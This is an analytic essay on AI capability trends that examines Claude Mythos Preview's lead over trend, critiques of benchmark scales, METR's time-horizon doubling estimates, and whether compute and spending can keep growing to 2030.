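The causes of past jumps matter more for AI than their exact frequency. Several happened because a technology that had been improving steadily crossed a threshold. The first aeroplane, in 1903, was about as fast as an ocean liner but could not have crossed an ocean. Planes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record for the fastest transatlantic crossing. When their range reached the 1,600 miles or so they needed, they crossed four times as fast as the fastest liner. An AI that became slightly more reliable and could then finish whole projects unaided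 would follow the same pattern. The jump to nuclear weapons had a different cause, a source of energy that no earlier explosive had used. Explosives had improved about fourfold over a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were then about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, weight for weight.

The study included only two AI trends, and neither contained a jump of ten years. The strength of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a single result four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. AlexNet, a neural network whose success in 2012 set off the modern boom in AI, was only a few years ahead of the trend in labelling images, though the researchers had just two years of earlier results for comparison. Two cases are too few to show that progress in AI is unusually smooth.

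Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in that rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the 1987 discovery. She only made a quick check, but if the pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

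### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

The best recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Hassabis called a "warning shot". Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic tracked progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, created by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic's earlier models had followed a nearly straight line on Anthropic's version, and Mythos Preview was clearly above that line.

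To measure the change, Anthropic drew one line through its earlier models and another through its later ones, and compared their slopes. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of three recent models marked the turning point. The range is wide because very few models came after the turning point. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic warned that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could change its score.

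The height above the line is easier to interpret. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend when it released its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, nine days later. That trend had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so the gap equals about five months of progress. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a similar lead for hacking skills alone. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

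Epoch AI limited this finding to exploiting known flaws. The evidence on finding new flaws was mixed. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much effort. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

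One of the model's most striking results also looks like a smaller advance when examined in detail. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But *How good is Mythos?* pointed out that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, so completing the last four was enough to turn a failure into a success.

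Extra compute probably explains much of the gain. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argued that Mythos is larger than Anthropic's Opus models, so it should be above a trend made up of smaller models. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Opus, which suggests a much bigger model but doesn't prove it. Later Opus models support this view. Thezvi wrote that Opus 4.7 was back "almost exactly on the line", and in late May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. If a new method had improved all of Anthropic's models equally, the Opus models should have risen above the line too.

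Anthropic instead attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and said that interviews with the people involved had ruled out significant help from AI. It published no details because it considered the research sensitive. The two explanations are compatible, since getting good results from a much larger model may itself take research. Outsiders can't tell how much model size and research each contributed, because the amount of compute used in training isn't public.

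If size was the main cause, Mythos Preview's gain was a one-off and later models should return to the old slope. Epoch AI's public index is consistent with that. It excludes Mythos Preview but includes Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Fable 5 scored 162.5, when the trend predicted 162.0. No model released by mid-August beat that score, although the trend line rose another 2.5 points. The data end there, before the stronger models of the autumn were released.

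Mythos Preview was a real advance, but its lead was only five to seven months, and it would take a leap of many years to count against Hassabis's first claim. It would not qualify as a jump in the AI Impacts study, where the smallest is ten years. That standard is too strict for AI, where even two years' progress in one release would transform the field, but Mythos Preview's lead was also well short of two years.

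### Whether any scale of AI capability has equal units

All these comparisons assume that a one-point increase on the index represents the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has this property. Temperature has it, since one more degree Celsius is the same increase anywhere on the scale, but exam scores do not. If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics and another scores 4, the first is probably better at the subject, but we can't conclude from this that the first is 50% better.

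Lewis showed that the units of the Epoch Capabilities Index come from the S-curve, σ, in its basic formula, score = σ(α(C − D)). C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The S-curve converts these into a score between 0 and 100%. With α at 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit below scores 27%, and a model two units above scores 88%. Going from 50% to 88% therefore counts as twice as large a gain in capability as going from 27% to 50%. That ratio follows from the choice of S-curve, not from anything observed about AI, and a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits the benchmark results about equally well.

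The apparent shape of progress depends on the units used to measure it. The index rises in nearly straight lines. METR, a research group, instead measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete half the time, which curves steeply upward. Lewis argued that the two charts show essentially the same progress in different units, because each equal gain in the score on METR's tasks roughly doubles the time horizon. He suggested that this happens because the time a person needs for a task grows explosively as the task gets harder. He also showed that time is a poor unit of capability. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If each extra minute were an equal gain, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

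The argument also casts doubt on the clearest apparent speed-up in the record. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, first came out in September 2024. Epoch AI found that its index rose by 6 points a year before then and by 14 points a year afterwards. Lewis noted that many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared at about the same time, and that they separated similar models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks did. He thought the apparent speed-up might come partly from giving "reasoning tests to the reasoning models". He admitted that his evidence was far from conclusive, because sharper benchmarks and a real speed-up would look much the same in the data.

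Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of the four measures it checked, but none on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Lewis took this as support for his view, because WeirdML is a single benchmark that did not change along with the models. Epoch AI suggested that WeirdML rewards skills that recent training has not focused on, because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, too few to rule out an acceleration. Both explanations remain possible. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that its index moved in November 2026 to a new statistical method that estimates uncertainty better. The change does not make the index's units equal.

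Even if Lewis is right, people can still mostly rank models, because a model that scores higher on a broad set of tests is probably more capable. They can also compare some gaps without a scale. Lewis's example was democracy, where the United States is much further from North Korea than from Iceland. For AI as a whole, he thought economic measures were the least bad, and otherwise preferred to ask about concrete matters, such as the number of security incidents.

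The sequence of record-setting models gives Hassabis's first claim some support, whatever units are used to measure progress. Epoch AI lists thirteen successive record-holders among reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026, a new one every seven or eight weeks. People could use each one before a better one replaced it. The number of steps depends partly on how often companies release models, since a company could split one large advance into many small releases. But several competing companies set these records, and a rival with a far better model would have had good reason to release it.

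We can also measure a jump by how many months other models take to match Mythos Preview on the same tests, which works even if the tests' scales don't have equal units. If the jump were worth many years of progress, other models would take years to catch up, unless the jump itself sped up their development. Anthropic's own Opus models had still not caught up after seven weeks.

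## How fast AI is improving, and where the trend points by 2030

Testing Hassabis's second claim, that AI's later stages come faster than its earlier ones, requires a measure that covers many years and was chosen before the results were known. METR's chart of time horizons comes closest. METR published the method in March 2025, before any 2026 models came out, though it has since changed the tasks twice. Much of the case for AGI around 2030 also rests on this chart, because extending the line by a few years leads to AI that can do a year of a person's work.

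### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. It has five steps:

1. METR gathers self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and sets up automatic scoring for each.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and records how long the successful attempts take.
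3. It runs an AI model on the same tasks, about six times each.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the model's time horizon, and plots it against the model's release date.

The people in the second step have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. About four of them usually attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half.

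*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) writes METR's curve as log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t), where p is the model's chance of success and t is the length of the task. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which p is 50%. The left-hand side is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If a model has a horizon of eight hours and β is 0.5, it has a 38% chance of success on a sixteen-hour task, 62% on a four-hour task and 82% on a one-hour task. METR adds release dates only when it draws the chart, so any exponential growth comes from the results and not from the formula.

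A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon has about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a whole, but its chance varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed had never seen the tasks before, so METR compares the horizon with what a new employee or freelancer could do in that time. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

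### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the end of that period, had a horizon of about an hour. According to METR's summary, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models at the time almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, but rarely succeeded at tasks that took more than about four hours. If the trend continued to the end of the decade, METR expected AI to carry out month-long projects on its own.

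There were already hints of a faster pace in August 2025, when Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. He still considered this mildly disappointing for people who expected very fast progress. He had seen reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) might bring an eight-hour horizon by that summer, but GPT-5 fell well short of that.

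In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which helped to make the estimates for the best models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the uncertainty interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. The new central estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

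The new tasks also made recent progress look faster, because they lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon by more than half, to under four minutes, and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) |
| January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days |
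| November 2026 | latest update, with new tasks | about 3.6 months, or 110 days |

The last row comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November. They found that the best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old set, as well as some that call for judgement, on which models remain weaker.

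### Few long tasks and estimated human times

METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy. Its *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledged that even the January set was nearly too easy within weeks. When a model solves almost everything, the estimate of its horizon depends on the few tasks it still fails, which makes the estimate very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not find an upper limit for its horizon. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic.

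Longer tasks are expensive to make. Lee (2026) wrote in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. If METR wanted four people to attempt a task that takes a working month, it would have to pay for about 670 hours of skilled work, and some of them might fail. So METR often estimates how long a task takes people instead of timing them. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January set. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the human times in the whole set were experts' estimates, used where METR had no valid timings. METR has the fewest timings for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models.

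On 29 November the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much METR's results depend on its estimates of how long tasks take people. METR treats these times as exact, but the reanalysis allowed for uncertainty from tasks that only a few people had attempted, failed attempts, and tasks that nobody had finished. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because when some people fail a task, the successful times understate its difficulty. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

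The doubling time is robust because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If all the human times are half what they should be, every horizon is also halved and the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks proportionally with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler raised a possible error of this kind but lacked the data to test it. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, making the recorded times for those tasks too short. This would understate the horizons of the newest models most, and the real doubling time would be shorter than METR's figure.

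METR's measurements are good evidence of how fast the time horizon is growing, but much weaker evidence of its current length. Comparing scores from different sets of tasks is also risky. Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours on the old tasks in February 2026, and the best public model scored 27 hours on the new ones in November. A 12-hour score probably represents a different level of ability on each set, so these results are weak evidence of a sharp slowdown, even though they imply only a little over one doubling in nine months.

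### Whether progress is still speeding up

The doubling time has roughly halved since METR's first estimate, but growth is superexponential only if the doubling time keeps shrinking. METR's recent figures show little sign of this. It estimated 89 days in January for models released since 2024, and about 110 in November. Because the tasks changed, the rise doesn't show a slowdown, but if each doubling had been clearly quicker than the last, the November figure should have been well below 89. The simplest reading is that progress sped up around 2024 and has kept a roughly steady pace since.

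Some of the drop in doubling time may come from changes in the tasks used to measure it. METR's January revision compared two sets of tasks over the same period, with mostly the same models, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. New tasks can therefore shorten the measured doubling time by about a fifth without any change in the models. That effect is too small to explain the whole drop from seven months to 3.6.

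Nguyen and Fithian found a subtler problem in how METR relates task length to difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was barely more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that the horizons had grown exponentially.

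This matters for any trend that starts in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about five minutes, which is inside the flat stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had a horizon of about an hour. Small gains in ability could account for most of that increase, which may be why the 89-day figure is so short.

A comparison over longer periods points the other way. The horizon grew from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 5.7 months. It then doubled every 4.4 months to reach 27 hours in November 2026. The doublings sped up, but they should have slowed if ability had improved at a steady rate, because the first period covered the easy stretch and the second came after it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 27-hour figure comes from the new tasks. If it is off by a factor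 of 2.3 in either direction, the second doubling time could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.9 months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't use the time tasks take people, has followed a similar pattern. It has risen 2.3 times as fast with reasoning models as it did with other models, while METR's time horizon has doubled every 3.6 months instead of every 7, or 1.9 times as fast. The index has also stayed close to a straight line since the change. Epoch AI considered seven trend shapes when it looked for acceleration, including a constant rate, a single change of slope, and curves that keep steepening.

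The index and METR's chart agree, which is some evidence that the faster pace is real. But they are not fully independent, because both depend heavily on tasks that a computer can score. Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in coding and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training. The agreement also doesn't rule out Lewis's suspicion that new, sharper benchmarks exaggerated the index's speed-up.

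A further acceleration in 2026 is harder to establish. Benjamin Todd looked for one that spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview within about five months. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two. But when outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's scale, it was on trend. A reader pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic data. The first compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's earlier models, and the second compared it with everyone's. Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the index, so it could have sped up by catching up with them.

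Todd considered four explanations for Mythos Preview's lead:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic catching up.
- Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training compute, which it could not keep repeating.
- The model had learned general skills of planning and correcting mistakes, which would keep paying off on longer and longer tasks.
- AI was already making Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress had become about three times as fast.

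He thought the first two most plausible. Anthropic's researchers reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but he suspected the true figure was nearer 1.6. Because research also needs computing power, he expected this to make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, far too little to explain the jump.

Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored within half a point of Epoch AI's trend line, and METR judged Mythos 5 roughly on trend. But METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That could be the start of a second change of pace, although the estimate covers only one company and Anthropic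 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra's experience shows the risk of concluding too early that progress has accelerated. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. By late November the best public model had reached 27 hours. The comparison is rough because of the new tasks, but her January forecast now looks fairly accurate.

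If AGI arrives, the time horizon will also have to leave its exponential path at some point, because an AI that could match skilled people on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. Todd reported that many people expect this to happen once AI can plan and correct itself well enough for projects of several weeks, because the same skills should then work for projects of several months. A reader objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can deliver a large feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily ready to lead a project that lasts for years. The objection is reasonable, but senior programmers exist, so the further skills can be learned. We can't tell from the present data whether AI will learn them quickly. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the years from 2019 to early 2025 much better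 than a hyperbola did, but a gentle bend in the next few doublings would be hard to detect at first.

### Where the trend leads by 2030

If the horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every D months, it reaches T hours after D × log₂(T/27) months. A working month (about 167 hours) is 2.6 doublings away, and a working year (about 2,000 hours) is 6.2 doublings away.

These horizons are for 50% success, and most employers would want a higher success rate. At 80% the horizons are much shorter. In the figures Todd used, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%. He estimated from Mythos Preview's other scores that its horizons were about 40 hours at 50% and 6 hours at 80%. If similar ratios hold now, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of two to four hours at 80%. The table uses the larger ratio, 14, which adds 3.8 doublings.

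| Target | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 3.6 months | Date if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 2.6 | September 2027 | mid-2028 |
| Working year, 50% success | 6.2 | October 2028 | mid-2030 |
| Working month, 80% success | 6.4 | October 2028 | August 2030 |
| Working year, 80% success | 10.0 | November 2029 | September 2032 |

METR found that the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at very similar rates, so requiring more reliability delays each date without changing the growth rate. With the smaller gap between the two horizons that Todd estimated for Mythos Preview, the 80% dates would come four months earlier at the fast rate and seven or eight months earlier at the slow one.

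The dates in the table depend less on today's horizon than on how fast it doubles. Suppose the true horizon is 2.3 times longer or shorter than 27 hours, the largest shift in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. That is 1.2 doublings, so every date moves by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. The choice between the two rates moves the date when the 50% horizon reaches a working year by 21 months. By the end of 2030, the horizon would be about 1.8 working years if it doubles every seven months, and about 180 if it doubles every 3.6 months. Nobody could time a person on a task that takes 180 working years, so the measure would have lost its meaning by then.

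Moderate acceleration in the trend affects the forecast less than the choice of doubling time, at least for the first few years. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in April 2028, about five months sooner than if every doubling took 3.6 months. The accelerating curve would reach infinity in November 2029. In early 2028, someone looking at the chart might still be unsure whether the trend was accelerating or steady.

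METR originally expected AI to be able to complete month-long projects by the end of the decade, which now looks cautious. Even if the 50% horizon went back to doubling every seven months, it would pass a working month in 2028. All the dates assume that companies can keep increasing their computing power about as fast as they have so far. A shortage of chips, money or electricity would push the dates back.

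Hassabis's forecast of AGI in 2030, give or take a year, fits these figures. Todd also thought that something like AGI would probably arrive in three to four years if the trends continued, and that it could arrive in one or two if they accelerated. But the table contains no date for AGI. A model with a horizon of one working year at 50% success could finish half of all year-long software projects of a certain kind. It could still lack abilities that Hassabis includes in his definition, such as great scientific creativity or an understanding of the physical world.

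### Tidy tasks and untidy work

METR acknowledges that its tasks are well specified, need no knowledge of a particular workplace, and can be scored by a program. Most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody can score automatically. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold difference is about 6.6 doublings. If AI had a horizon a hundred times shorter on some kind of work than on software, and improved equally fast on both, that work would be two years behind at the fast rate and nearly four years behind at the slow one.

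Transformer's *Against the METR graph* first objects that the tasks behind the chart are unrealistic, and complains that people share it as if it measured how soon AI could replace much of the world's office work. Kwa and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They rated their tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work such as unclear goals or changing conditions, and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but had improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy ones. If that pattern extends to ordinary work, the chart shows roughly the right rate of improvement but much too high a level of ability. It may not extend that far, because even METR's messier tasks were tidy by the standards of most offices.

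Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data from real work. OpenAI and Google have both published estimates of how long a task their models can handle when their own staff use them. Naam compared these with an extrapolation that converts Epoch index scores into METR horizons. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at 80% success, which was 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. When he compared figures for the same models, the gaps were smaller, at 33 and 41 times.

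Naam's widest gaps are partly due to an extrapolation that went beyond the evidence. METR's own result in November was 27 hours at 50% success, not 80%. If the 80% horizon is two to four hours, as the earlier ratios suggest, it is still ten to twenty times OpenAI's figure, a difference of between three and four doublings.

Naam also discusses the reply that some of the tasks people give AI at work are impossible. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no model could succeed 80% of the time at any task length. METR avoids this problem by choosing tasks with clear instructions and known criteria for success. But if impossible tasks explained everything, OpenAI's figure would hardly grow as models improved. It did grow between June and October, though much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

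That slower growth challenges the chart more seriously than the low level does. A low level delays the dates by a fixed number of doublings, while a longer doubling time makes the delay grow with each doubling. But four months at one company is too short a record to establish a trend, and people may give a model harder work as they come to trust it, which would hide some of its improvement. Other checks on realistic work also suggest that the level is low. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the models at the top of Epoch AI's index met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

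### The rising cost of a run

A model can sometimes do better by working for longer, which costs more. If each new record takes more money per attempt, some of the growth in time horizons comes from spending rather than better models. Long tasks can be expensive. On one of the largest tasks in Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, an AI worked for 19 days without human help in a single run that cost $2,600, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

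The usual reply is that people cost more. Kwa and colleagues found that most successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have charged. Todd estimated that an hour-long coding task costs about $0.30 with AI and $30 with a person. At $30 an hour, the $2,600 spent on the MirrorCode run would buy about 87 hours of human work, so the run was good value if the AI succeeded and a person would have needed more than about two working weeks.

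That last condition matters for long tasks. An employer who pays for runs that succeed half the time needs two attempts on average for each success, and also has to find out which attempts worked. For a short programming task, an automatic test can do that with almost no effort. For a project worth months of human work, checking the result might take a skilled person days. The comparison also does not account for whether there are enough chips to run many such projects, however cheap each one is beside a salary.

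## Whether compute, money and power can keep growing to 2030

Anyone who predicts a date by extending METR's trend assumes that the causes of past progress will keep working as strongly as before. Most of that progress came from larger training runs, better algorithms, more reinforcement learning, and more computing while a model works on an answer. All four depend on a growing supply of chips, and therefore on money and electricity.

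### What has driven progress so far

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six times. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Until 2024, most training compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. More compute allows developers to train a bigger model on more text.

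Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Benjamin Todd estimated in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, 2025, updated October 2026) that this requirement falls tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. If training compute also grows fourfold in a year, the combined effect is the same as using 12 times as much compute with the old algorithms.

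Reinforcement learning has grown fastest. In this method, a model tries problems whose answers a computer can check, and the developer adjusts it to make the successful lines of reasoning more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used only about $1 million worth of compute for this training on its R1 model, released in January 2025. By October 2026, according to Todd, reinforcement learning used most of the compute in training. Pretraining still worked, but it had grown more slowly because companies had found a better use for their chips.

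Models also give better answers when they spend longer on each one. OpenAI's models produced more than 100 billion tokens in solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. At 300 tokens a minute, Todd's estimate of the speed of human thought, that is about 2,800 working years. Capacity for this is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

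Spending more per answer mostly gives earlier access to abilities that would have arrived later anyway. Todd estimates that someone could pay 100,000 times the usual price to get a result that would otherwise be two years away. If the usual price is a dollar, that result costs $100,000, which is cheap for an important problem. Increasing the spending another 100,000 times would bring the cost to $10 billion.

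### Whether reinforcement learning gave a one-off boost

Early in 2026, some people who follow METR's chart argued that the faster pace since 2024 would fade for a similar reason. When reinforcement learning was a tiny share of training, companies could increase it enormously without buying many more chips. Once it took up most of the training budget, it could grow only as fast as the budget. They expected that in 2026 or 2027 time horizons would go back to doubling every seven months.

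Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and reaches 50% two years later, while total training compute grows fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning compute then grows 800-fold in two years, or about 28-fold a year. After that, its share can only double once more, so it soon grows no faster than the total. If progress depended only on reinforcement learning compute, it would slow by a factor of about 2.4 (ln 28 / ln 4). That is a bigger slowdown than the return from 3.6-month doublings to seven-month ones.

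The argument's arithmetic is sound, but progress in 2026 did not slow as predicted. METR's November estimate of the doubling time was still 3.6 months. That estimate could miss a recent slowdown, because it is based on several years of models and so changes slowly. The time horizon at 80% success is a more direct check. It was about one hour for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and, according to 80,000 Hours, about three hours for the best models in September. That is a doubling about every 4.4 months, whereas doubling every seven months would have given two hours. The difference is small for such a noisy measure, so it is evidence against a slowdown but does not rule one out.

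AI improved at mathematics faster than even optimists expected. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models had solved nearly all of it by September 2026. METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, which suggests that progress isn't slowing.

Other sources of progress may have taken over. Much of Mythos Preview's lead probably came from a bigger pretraining run, and companies have since begun training large groups of agents to work together. Todd expects new sources to keep appearing, because one has appeared every year or two and researchers start looking for the next when they see the current one weakening. But this has happened only a few times, all while compute was growing several-fold a year. Researchers may find new sources much more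 slowly when they have fewer additional chips for experiments.

### Why 2030 might be special

Todd's larger argument is that AI will either reach something like AGI by about 2030 or start to improve more slowly. It has three premises:

1. Rapid progress needs compute and the number of researchers to keep growing exponentially.
2. Neither can grow at its present rate much beyond 2030.
3. Only AI that does much of the research itself, or earns trillions of dollars, could remove those limits.

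"The moment of truth will be around 2028–2032," he wrote. If the argument is right, AGI is more likely to arrive in the next few years than in any later period of the same length, because the inputs will be growing fastest then.

The first premise fits the history well. It applies to algorithms as well as compute, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the number of machine-learning papers has been doubling roughly every two years. Todd thinks there will be enough talent until the end of the decade, but that growth in the supply will probably slow in the early 2030s.

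In his example of a slowdown, training compute grows by only about 50% a year from 2029, and progress that used to take two years takes three to five. The lower figure is roughly what results if algorithms still improve threefold a year. Compute and algorithms together would then give a 4.7-fold gain each year instead of a 12-fold one, so the same progress would take 3.2 years. If growth in the number of researchers also slowed sharply, he thinks that progress might take five to seven years.

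Computing power would keep growing during a slowdown of that kind. Suppose the world's yearly purchases of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year until 2029 and by 56% a year afterwards, and nobody retired any chips. The total installed would still grow by 94% in the first year of the slowdown, 75% in the second and 67% in the third. AGI could therefore arrive a few years into the slowdown, a possibility that "AGI by 2030 or a slowdown" leaves out. Todd himself thinks that if AI is close to AGI by 2029, it could still get there in the early 2030s.

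### How many years the largest budgets could pay for

The second premise is easiest to test with money. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about $40 billion a year. Its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. The table starts from $40 billion a year in August 2026 and shows when one company's annual spending would reach each amount.

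| Spending per year | Growing fourfold a year | Growing threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $770 billion | October 2028 | April 2029 |
| $3 trillion | September 2029 | July 2030 |
| $10 trillion | August 2030 | August 2031 |

The first amount is what Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together were on course to invest in 2026, according to Epoch AI. These five companies, known as hyperscalers, own most of the world's AI data centres. The last amount is nearly a tenth of what the world economy produces. One laboratory could perhaps spend as much as all five hyperscalers do now, which leaves about two more years of growth at Anthropic's current rate. Raising that limit 13-fold would add less than two years, so the premise doesn't depend on knowing exactly how much the world would be willing to spend.

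The hyperscalers are already near the limit of what they can fund from their own operations. Their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, according to Epoch AI figures reported by The Decoder. On those trends, spending would overtake operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that this happened a quarter earlier, though the companies remained extraordinarily profitable. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the year to March, but the cash left after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion (The Next Web, 2026).

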